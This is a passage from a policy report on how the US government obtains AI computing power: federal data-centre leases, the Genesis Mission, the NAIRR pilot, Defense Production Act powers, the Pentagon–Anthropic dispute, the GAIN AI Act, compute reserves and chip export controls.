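In January 2025 President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find federal sites for AI data centres and lease them to developers, who would pay for construction and supply new clean power. In July 2025 President Trump replaced that order with one to speed up permits for data centres. The new order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer suitable sites and the Pentagon to competitively lease land on military bases. A project qualifies if, for example, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or its developer commits at least $500 million.

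The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025. A day after Trump's order, it selected four of them: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Old nuclear sites have room, security and often strong power connections. In October, the Air Force offered developers about 3,100 acres on five bases.

The agency, as landlord, invites proposals for a site, chooses a developer and negotiates a lease. The developer then arranges finance, permits and electricity, builds the data centre and sells the computing to its own customers. The developer or its customers own the chips. Under the main statute for leasing military land, the tenant must pay at least market value in rent, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind can include facilities and services, so a base could in principle take part of its rent as computing time.

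If the lease does not reserve any computing power, the agency has no priority over other customers when the data centre is full. It receives rent, and perhaps a say over security and who may own the tenant company. This is the cheapest arrangement for the Treasury, but it is also the weakest source of computing power for the agency. It may overlap with the laboratory partnerships, since the Energy Department cited the July 2025 permitting order when it announced Solstice and Equinox.

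### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the Trump administration's attempt to join much of this computing into one service. In 2024 the Department of Energy was already promoting a similar programme, called FASST, to build powerful AI systems for science, security and energy with companies and universities (*DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, 2024).

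Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to operate an American Science and Security Platform that combines laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud computing with scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges and 90 days, until 22 February 2026, to identify the federal computing, storage and networking available to the mission. That inventory was to include the department's own machines, its cloud services and resources available through industry partners. By 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order, the Secretary was to "seek to demonstrate" that the platform worked for at least one challenge.

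The Genesis Mission executive order does not fund any computer purchases. Lockwood notes that it directs the Department of Energy to identify resources, and reads it as redirecting existing investment. Sokhansanj and Arnold note in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025) that the full plan depends on Congress for new money and legal authority. Soon after the order, in December 2025, the department announced more than $320 million to begin building the platform and related AI capabilities, using money from Trump's 2025 tax and spending law and other appropriations (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025).

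The department showed the platform in public on 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline, in a pre-recorded video that played after several delays, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Users sign in once with an account from their own institution, choose an AI model through a "Model Access Gateway", and start work without waiting for a purchase. They can also use supercomputers and laboratory data. *Genesis Mission*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), describes the American Science Cloud, which links the laboratories' computing, as the platform's foundation. In June, NNSA (2026) had already presented Aires Tide, a test flight vehicle that its engineers developed with AI and high-performance computing, as the platform's "first tangible demonstration".

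By July more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists challenges from childhood cancer to the faster design of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The $5 billion includes research awards, datasets and facilities contributed by agencies, so it is not a computing budget. A first round of awards gave 342 organisations access to the platform, and laboratories led 87 of the projects, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). Open science, weapons work and industry now all use the same programme, but the order sets no shares for them.

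Demand far exceeded the first awards. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, said it had received over 5,000 proposals. By October there were 297 projects, about 6% of that number, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Applicants were asking for research money as well as computing, so the ratio does not measure a shortage of chips.

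Gil told Axios that the Genesis Mission needs more research money from Congress and a bipartisan law to make it last. He rejected reports that the department's science office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By late 2026 the department had built a working entry point and opened one new supercomputer, Lux, but most of the additional computing was still to come.

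### What classified work adds

Secret work makes all these arrangements slower and more expensive. The building that houses the computers needs guards, controlled entry and sometimes shielding against stray electronic signals. Agencies keep separate networks for different levels of secrecy, so an analyst with secret data cannot use an idle cluster on an unclassified network. Moving a machine onto a classified network is hard to reverse, because its storage then holds secret data. An agency may therefore have spare capacity on one network and a queue on another.

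Administrators and repair technicians need security clearances, which can take months to obtain, and a chipmaker's best engineer for a particular fault may not have one. Updates also take longer, because staff must check new software, transfer it to the isolated network and often get security officials' approval before installing it. AI models go through the same process, which makes it hard to meet NSPM-11's requirement that national security staff get new models without delay.

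### Does the government need its own machines?

Simulation is the best reason for agencies to own their computers. Weapons physicists usually calculate with 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can accumulate over billions of steps. AI can work with far less precise numbers, and chipmakers increasingly design for the AI market because it is larger. AMD stresses that Discovery will have full 64-bit hardware. Gil has said that the laboratories also need "a new generation of AI supercomputers" to complement their high-precision machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). If commercial clouds stock mainly low-precision chips, NNSA will have to keep ordering some of its own machines.

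Guaranteed access is a good reason for an agency to own a computer, but only for some uses. If a laboratory owns its machine, government officials decide whose job stops when it is full, and no supplier can disconnect it during a dispute. Reserved cloud capacity provides much of the same assurance while the contract lasts, provided the company honours it.

Agencies that own their supercomputers still depend on chip designers and AI developers. Every machine in the table uses AMD or Nvidia chips, and the laboratories need those companies for spare parts and software. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer. A vendor cannot easily switch off a copy on the government's own machine, but it can decline to supply the next version.

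AI hardware ages very quickly, which offsets some of the benefits of owning it. Laboratories often keep a large machine for five years or more. At the current growth rate of AI computing, a machine's share of the world total falls to about one four-hundredth of its original value in five years. A cloud company can move older chips to less demanding customers, while a laboratory generally has to keep using what it bought. Staffing is also a constraint, because supercomputers need specialists in networks, cooling and parallel software, and AI companies can pay them much more than a laboratory can.

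The government seems to need its own machines for weapons simulation, for its most sensitive data, and as a fallback if a supplier withdraws. The case for owning machines is much weaker for everyday inference, because demand changes quickly and several companies offer similar services. Machines on the scale of the current laboratory systems also could not match the companies at training frontier models. The shared machines might be a good compromise, depending on how the partners divide computing time, but that is the least public part of the agreements.

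### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could settle some of this in the annual defence bill. The negotiated text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December 2026 and did not yet have a bill number. None of the headings for research sections 211 to 243 mentions buying or building AI computing for the Pentagon. The nearest are a pilot programme on data security for AI systems (section 234), a demonstration of a "warfighting data ecosystem" (237) and a study of the department's semiconductor requirements (243). Recent defence acts have put many of their AI provisions in a later title on cyberspace, so there may be a computing provision elsewhere in the bill. Even then, the Pentagon would need a separate appropriation to buy the chips.

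## Computing power for university and independent researchers

Most university and nonprofit researchers can use only a few AI chips. Federal laboratories give outside scientists some time on their computers, but the main programme for AI research is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. In September 2026, NSF funded an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. A bill to establish NAIRR in law was then pending in Congress.

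### The shortage of chips

In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) contrasts these figures with companies' production of nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Epoch AI found none from academia.

Cost limits how much computing power universities can get. Companies can raise capital against the revenue they expect from a model, while university laboratories mostly buy chips with grants. NSF made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal 2025, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Spending also varies widely among universities. Across 146 leading research universities, Allen and Taufer found that median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in the states that an NSF programme targets for extra research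 support and $14.9 million elsewhere.

Four GPUs are enough for a lot of publishable work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. Studies of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, used significantly more but made up only 13% of the papers. The median may be too low. Only about one paper in six gave a number, and where the researchers could compare a paper with its author's own account, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated.

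It is less clear how much the shortage holds researchers back. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites one study in which most academics did not feel computing power was their main constraint, and several others that found a lack of it limited academics' contribution to frontier research. Both findings could be right, because researchers choose questions that suit the chips they have, and a count of accepted papers leaves out projects nobody attempted.

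### How the NAIRR pilot works

A task force appointed by Congress proposed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). NSF launched the NAIRR pilot in response to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and Biden endorsed the pilot again in NSM-25. The pilot kept running after President Trump revoked the order, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*.

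By autumn 2025, 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners were contributing to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. Most of the federally funded chips are in university supercomputing centres. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists about 1,360 Nvidia H100s and closely related chips at five centres, along with many older chips. Companies contribute cloud time, software and access to models. In January 2026, Microsoft and IBM were among the cloud providers, and OpenAI and Anthropic offered their models.

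An applicant writes a proposal of under three pages that sets out the scientific goal, the computing and technical support the project needs, and the team's experience. The proposal must show how the applicant calculated the request, preferably from test runs. At least two reviewers assess each proposal in a roughly monthly cycle. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful proposals to machines, and may reduce the amount or substitute another machine. Applicants hear within three months, and successful ones get access one to three weeks later. They have 12 months to use the award and must make their results openly available. For a first trial, a start-up award offers one resource for up to three months, with a review within two weeks.

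The National AI Research Resource pilot had supported over 800 research projects by September 2026, according to NSF. Figures on unmet demand are much scarcer. In the first round, in 2024, reviewers approved 50 projects but the pilot had resources for only 35, which left 30% without an immediate award, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. NSF's September announcement did not include the number of rejected proposals.

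### One award in chip-hours

Awards vary in size. For example, David Baker, a University of Washington biochemist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. If each hour means one hour on one Nvidia A100 chip, the award would keep four chips running continuously for 52 days.

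Nvidia rates the A100 at about 3.1 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. The comparison is a 90-day training run on all 200,000 chips that xAI's Colossus had in March 2025, which is probably a low estimate for a frontier run in late 2026. Both calculations again assume that chips run at 40% of top speed.

| | Award | Training run on Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 5,000 | 432 million |
| Operations per chip per second, at top speed | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
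| Total FLOP at 40% of top speed | 2.2 × 10^21 | 6.2 × 10^26 |

The training run is about 280,000 times as large as the award, and Colossus could have done all the award's computing work in roughly 28 seconds. If NSF counted hours on a whole Lonestar machine with three A100s, the award would be three times as large, but the training run would still be more than 90,000 times its size.

Pooling the awards would not close the gap either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot had allocated 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of computing by mid-2024. That was probably enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but too little for GPT-4. Nearly 90% of the pilot's capacity came from one old supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. If the 1,360 newer chips on the 2026 list were devoted to one job for a year, they would do about as much computing as Colossus does in two and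 a half days.

### The operations centre and the bill

On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the providers, run a single national portal, train and support users, and take over suitable functions from the pilot (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award averages $7 million a year and covers running the service. NSF's call for bids excluded direct research and buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. More chips would therefore have to come from other NSF programmes, other agencies or donors.

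The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in July 2023, would establish NAIRR in law. LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) records that the House Science Committee approved the current House version by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, and lists no floor vote as of early September. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the House then left Washington until after the November elections. Four senators introduced a companion bill on 29 April, but it had not advanced by June, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

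The two versions differ in how firmly they commit NSF to establishing NAIRR. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* would require it to do so within a year. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would require it to do so only if its director judged the pilot successful. Both require a free tier, but neither authorises a sum of money. Passage would make NAIRR harder for a later president to abolish, but its size would depend on each year's budget.

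### Arguments for and against public computing

Independent safety research is probably the best reason for the government to pay for researchers' computing. AI companies test their own models, but they have little commercial reason to publish unflattering results or study problems that don't affect their products. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) therefore recommends directing public computing to work industry is likely to neglect, including AI safety and security, neglected tropical diseases, and high-risk, high-reward research. The pilot has supported some of this work. Doctoral students at the University of Utah, for example, are using one of its machines to test whether compressed language models remain reliable and trustworthy.

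Public computing may also help competition. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) warns of resources consolidating in a few companies, and proposes paying infrastructure providers to offer training and computing to small businesses and other organisations that lack them. Start-ups with federal grants could apply to the pilot's general call when it opened in 2024. An award of this size is too small for building a frontier model, but a start-up can use it to test an idea before seeking investment.

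Training specialists takes the least computing. Dahan and colleagues give a sample request for a course in which 150 students each use a large GPU for 20 hours on a final project. That is 3,000 GPU-hours in total, less than Baker's award. Many of these students will work for the large companies, but agencies and universities need people with the same skills.

NAIRR could not support frontier training, which companies do on hundreds of thousands of chips, without a budget many times larger. Awards this small can still matter because most academic work does not involve training frontier models. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, 49% dealt with inference and 36% with adapting existing models, most often open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Safety researchers can study such a model's internal workings without training it, but a large one that needs 32 chips would use up 5,000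 chip-hours in six and a half days. Researchers can study the strongest closed models only if the developers grant access, however many chips the public owns.

More chips would not necessarily mean better science. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended to produce more-cited papers, but these institutions also have better-known researchers and more money. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached a more sceptical conclusion from papers at leading language-processing conferences. These results support making many moderate awards rather than a few very large ones.

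Donated credits carry the same risk of dependence on one vendor as those for the Genesis Mission, and in January 2026 the pilot listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause". Researchers who rely on a company's credits may also hesitate to criticise its models, and company representatives sit on the committee that matches projects to machines. Publicly owned machines are clearly preferable for safety research on a donor's own products. Applicants who want only government-funded resources have partial protection because they can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners. They would still mostly use Nvidia chips, since Nvidia made nearly all the GPUs in the public machines. The pilot offers a few systems with other designs, including some from Cerebras and Intel, but moving software to them takes work.

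Subsidies may also benefit the dominant firms. When a public centre buys chips, much of the money goes to Nvidia, and when NSF pays for cloud time, it goes to Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The same companies can hire the graduates and use the open results, although open results also help their competitors. At present the sums are too small to affect the market, and donated credits are not a payment from the Treasury. The objection would be stronger if Congress funded a much larger NAIRR mainly through cloud credits. NSF could reduce the problem by buying machines, which leaves the public with an asset, and by inviting bids from smaller cloud companies and rival chip designers.

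### Conditions on access

Providers of computing time can set conditions for access. The pilot requires users to work through an eligible organisation in the United States, although most of its resources are open to foreign citizens. This effectively excludes independent researchers without an institution, and the 2024 call barred applications from personal email addresses. Even among eligible institutions, use is uneven. According to Allen and Taufer, the universities with the most research activity accounted for 71% of the users of NSF's shared machines and about three-quarters of the computing time between 2014 and 2023.

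The bills would add security conditions. The Senate version would bar anyone who works for, or acts on behalf of, the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and would apply existing federal rules on research security. The House version would prohibit a participating organisation from operating "within a foreign country of concern", a category that includes the same four countries. Read literally, that could exclude New York University and Duke, which both have campuses in China. Users of the pilot have to publish their results, so restricting who can use the machines has little effect on who benefits from the research.

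NSF can also steer research through its list of priority topics, because reviewers score proposals partly on how well they fit the list. The pilot's first call was specifically for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, MeriTalk reported. By May 2024, AI safety was one of about a dozen focus areas, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The January 2026 list does not mention safety by name, but safety projects can still qualify under "interpretability, security and trust", which is part of a broader item on scientific discovery.

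Neither the published priorities nor the two bills reserve a share of computing for safety research. A reserved share would require NSF to define safety research, and applicants would have an incentive to relabel other work as safety research. But even a small share would be useful. A tenth of the pilot's newer chips would give 34 research groups four chips each.

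## Legal powers to put government or American buyers first

The Defense Production Act lets the President move an agency's order for scarce chips ahead of orders that companies placed earlier. Schadlow recounts in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* that Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the armed forces could restock quickly, and that later presidents have sometimes used it for purposes only loosely connected to defence. The Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Under the present Act, the government can buy a company's chips ahead of other customers but cannot confiscate them.

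### Priority-rated orders

Title I of the Act lets the President require a company to accept a contract and perform it before others. The legal test is whether the President considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The definition of national defence covers military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* describes how Congress has broadened it over the years. Servers for weapons simulation clearly qualify, but servers for cancer research probably do not unless an agency can connect them to one of the listed purposes.

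Presidents have delegated this power over most industrial goods to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also handles export controls. With Commerce's permission, the Pentagon places about 300,000 priority-rated orders a year. Most are rated "DO", which puts them ahead of commercial orders. Orders for a few of the most urgent programmes are rated "DX", which puts them ahead of DO orders too. The Act covers services and facilities as well as materials, so an agency could in principle place a rated order for cloud capacity.

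Suppose the Pentagon wants 500 AI servers with eight chips each. An American manufacturer builds 1,000 servers a month and has already sold its output for the coming year. On 1 March the Pentagon sends the manufacturer a contract with a DO rating, a delivery date of 30 June, a signature and a statement certifying that the order is for national defence.

The manufacturer has 15 working days to accept or reject the order. It must accept if it normally sells such servers and can meet the date, and it cannot charge the Pentagon more than it would charge a comparable customer. It then passes the rating on to its own suppliers, including the company that sells it the 4,000 AI chips. The rating has no legal force over TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or memory makers in South Korea, so it changes who gets the available chips but cannot make those factories produce more.

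In June, the Pentagon receives 500 of the month's 1,000 servers. The 500 commercial orders this displaces move to July, where they displace another 500, and the delay carries into the following months. Later customers each wait about half a month longer. If the manufacturer can make 50 extra servers a month from July, it needs ten months to catch up. BIS's regulations do not specify which commercial customers must wait, so a start-up could easily lose its place before a large cloud company does.

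Customers whose orders are delayed have little recourse, because the Act protects a company from damages when complying with a rated order makes it break another contract. Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas over airliners that arrived late while the manufacturer gave priority to military work for the Vietnam War. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned Eastern's award of about $25 million.

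The hypothetical order is for only 2% as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025. An order matching Colossus would take the manufacturer's entire output for 25 months, and its effect on other buyers would be much harder to defend as routine.

### Allocation and compulsory information

The President can also allocate scarce goods. An allocation order might require a cloud company to hold back capacity for future rated orders, or limit how many chips each buyer can have. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the President must meet a stricter test by finding that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption and hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service presents these findings as a condition for using Title I in general, but the statute requires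 them only for controlling civilian distribution.

The closest modern precedent is from the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop exports of masks and gloves until it had decided whether Americans needed them. A president could try the same with AI chips, but would have to determine that they were in short supply, which would be awkward while the administration was also approving chip sales to China.

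The Act also lets the President demand information from any person when "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer it. The government must first define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. It must usually keep the answers confidential. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, which is trivial for an AI company, but refusal can also lead to a prison sentence. In September 2021, during the chip shortage that idled car factories, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked chip companies for data on their stocks and orders and warned that she could compel them to answer. The government could use the same power to compile a register of who holds AI chips, but only if doing so served the Act's purposes.

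### The Act and AI companies

In his executive order of October 2023, President Biden used the information power in the Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the requirement was about to take effect. Critics objected that Congress had written the Act to manage industrial supply, not to oversee a new technology. No court settled the question before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

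Trump's Pentagon went further and threatened to use the Act to change the terms on which it received an AI model. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of its model, Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Act to make it adapt the model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Amodei confirmed both threats in a public statement two days later.

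Anthropic already supplied Claude to the armed forces, but objected to its use for mass surveillance within the United States and for operations in which the model makes final targeting decisions without human intervention. According to DW, Amodei said these exceptions had not, to the company's knowledge, held back military adoption. He also pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

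Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the legal answer depended on what the Pentagon was demanding, and that ambiguities in the statute helped both sides. An order for more of the existing service on the existing terms would be the easiest to justify. An order for the same model without its usage restrictions would be harder to justify, because BIS's regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, and it is debatable whether a usage policy is such a term. An order to retrain Claude would be harder still, because a supplier can also refuse an order for something it does not sell. But BIS could amend those regulations, and the statute itself is much broader.

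The Pentagon did not test these arguments. When the deadline passed on 27 February, Hegseth chose the supply-chain label and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. The dispute therefore set no precedent on whether the Act can force a developer to provide a model on the government's terms, but it showed that a supplier's conditions can limit an agency's access to AI no matter how many chips it has. NSPM-11's clause on vendor control addressed this problem in June.

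### An expiry date in December 2026

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim criticized the threat, warning that using the Act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). That support matters because most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

In December 2025 Congress extended the government's powers under the Defense Production Act from 30 January to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding law signed on 2 September extended them again, to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), after passing the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48 (GovConWire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). On 8 December the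 U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed funding agencies until 19 March 2027, but Congress had not yet passed it. Without an extension in that bill or another, the government could not place new rated orders under the Act after 11 December. The powers last lapsed in October and November 2025. The Act's protection from damages claims does not expire.

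The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would renew the powers for longer, to 30 September 2031, but with changes. It would limit priority orders to public health emergencies and to national emergencies and natural disasters declared by the President. Because a president can declare a national emergency without a vote in Congress, this limit would be weaker than it looks. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and set up a subcommittee on emerging technology to consider AI and semiconductors, among other fields. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 on 15 April, but by 13 August it had no companion bill in the Senate.

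In June, House members also offered versions of the renewal as amendments to the annual defence bill. Representative French Hill's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives) would have changed only the expiry year, to 2031. Another proposal (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have limited any control of civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. This limit would allow an emergency allocation of chips but not a permanent quota.

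People disagree about the Act's proper scope. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. But it is still used for its original purpose. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to increase weapons supplies that the war with Iran had depleted, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). Buying servers for a military programme would be close to that purpose, unlike changing a model's permitted uses.

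### The GAIN AI Act

The Defense Production Act favours orders that serve national defence, whereas the GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks sponsored with support from Warren, would have favoured American buyers in general. A chipmaker would have needed an export licence to sell advanced AI chips to countries of concern, above all China. To get one, it would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving the foreign customer better terms. The bill did not require chipmakers to give Americans a discount or put them ahead of buyers in allied countries.

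The Senate included the measure in its defence bill for fiscal 2026, which it passed 77–20 on 9 October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, and White House officials urged Congress to leave it out. Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported it. House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final bill in early December, and Trump signed the bill later that month. The Commerce Department adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 chip rule, under which exporters certify that American supply is sufficient.

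Much of the argument was about whether American buyers were short of chips. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, and in September 2025 it said it had enough H100 and H200 chips, its previous generation, to fill every order without delay. But in November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that sales of the newer Blackwell chips were "off the charts" and that cloud GPUs were sold out.

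These statements can both be true because they describe different products. An American company waiting for Blackwell chips may not want an H200, and is even less likely to want the weaker H20 that Nvidia designed for China. But the products draw on the same supplies of packaging and memory, which limited output in 2025, so a chip made for China could use capacity that might have gone into one for an American buyer. How often this happens depends on how easily factories can switch between models, which is hard for outsiders to observe.

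The bill's strictness would therefore have depended on the definition of a backlog. If any unfilled American order counted, a chipmaker could almost never have certified that it had no backlog, and the bill would have worked as a ban. If only orders for the same model counted, Nvidia could have kept selling older or specially weakened chips to China. American companies might also have ordered chips they did not need to keep them from Chinese competitors.

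Even a real shortage would not necessarily justify the bill as a way to help small buyers. First refusal at the market price would not help university laboratories, which are mostly short of money. Large cloud companies would most clearly have benefited, because they can afford to buy whatever becomes available. The bill makes more sense as a way to restrict China's supply, but then it has to be compared with ordinary export controls.

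### A reserve of computing power

Priority rules determine who gets chips first when they are scarce, while a reserve would give the government computing power before an emergency begins. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a strategic national reserve of computing power made "a lot of sense", provided it was for the benefit of the government, not private companies. OpenAI would still gain if a public reserve expanded the supply of data centres or if the government ran OpenAI's models on it.

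Stockpiling unused AI chips would be a poor investment. Oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve stays useful for decades, but the computing power a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a chip stored for four years performs like a new one that costs about a quarter of its original price. Stored chips also need servers, electricity, cooling and trained staff before anyone can use them.

A working data centre is a more sensible reserve. Researchers could use it in normal times and give way in an emergency, so the government would get some value from the hardware before it became outdated. The government would still have to replace the hardware every few years, and Congress would have to keep paying for it. The reserve would be much like the laboratory supercomputers the government already owns, except that all its users would have agreed in advance to be interrupted.

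The government could instead buy call options on private data centres, which would give it the right, but not the obligation, to buy computing capacity later at an agreed price. An agency would pay a cloud company an annual fee, and the company would promise to hand over a set number of chips within, say, 48 hours of a request. The 2025 AI Action Plan makes a related proposal for priority access in a national emergency. In the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, an older model, airlines promise aircraft for military emergencies and in return become eligible for peacetime government business.

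A rough calculation shows when an option to rent chips is cheaper than owning them. If the government wants 10,000 chips, and buying, housing and running each one costs $50,000 over four years, ownership costs $125 million a year. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour and the option fee is 10% of a full year's rent, the fee is about $26 million.

| Days of emergency use in a year | Cost of owning | Cost of option and rent |
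|---|---|---|
| 0 | $125 million | $26 million |
| 30 | $125 million | $48 million |
| 137 | $125 million | $125 million |
| 365 | $125 million | $289 million |

On these assumptions, the option is cheaper if the government needs the chips for fewer than 137 days a year. The fee is the least certain number because there is no established market for this kind of promise. A cloud company would probably have to offer a discount to find customers who accept interruption, and it would want a higher fee when chips are scarce. The comparison also leaves out the value of the research that an owned machine could support in quiet years.

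Under the Defense Production Act, the government can already place a rated order in an emergency, without paying beforehand for the right to do so. A rated order takes priority over unrated orders. But a company has up to 15 working days to answer an ordinary DO order, and the displaced customers bear the cost. A contract signed in advance would let an agency settle the price, clear staff for secret work and test its software on the machines before an emergency. The Act would then be a fallback if the company refused to honour the contract.

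Options seem the better choice for sudden surges in inference, such as an intelligence agency might face in a war, because trained models can run on many kinds of hardware in many places. Options are poorly suited to the most secret work because a commercial data centre cannot become a classified one in 48 hours. Classified capacity would have to be ready beforehand, with regular drills to check that it is available.

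## How export controls on AI chips are written

A US company needs an export licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell its best AI chips to China. The decision depends on how powerful the chip is, where it will go and who owns the buyer. BIS has rewritten these tests several times since October 2022. Most revisions closed a gap that chipmakers or buyers had found, but in 2025 the administration also changed its mind about what the controls were for. Congress may now put some of the tests into law through the annual defence bill, which negotiators released on 8 December 2026 and which had not become law by 9 December.

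### What needs a licence

The controls cover AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Each item has a code on the Commerce Control List. Most data-centre AI chips come under 3A090, and computers built around them come under 4A090.

The codes also apply to chips made abroad. Nvidia's processors are made in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment. A shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai therefore needs a US licence. So does a later resale from one foreign country to another, which the regulations call a reexport.

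BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and chip rules generally treat Macau the same way. The stricter treatment also applies to a company operating elsewhere if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Beijing company cannot avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

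BIS shares license applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and an interagency committee handles disagreements. The regulations set the policy officials start from when they review an application. Officials normally refuse applications that face a presumption of denial. In case-by-case review, they weigh the particular sale and can still turn down an applicant who meets every published condition. Separate rules restrict sales to named companies and to military users, regardless of the chip.

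### How the rules measure a chip

Total processing performance, or TPP, combines a chip's speed with the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

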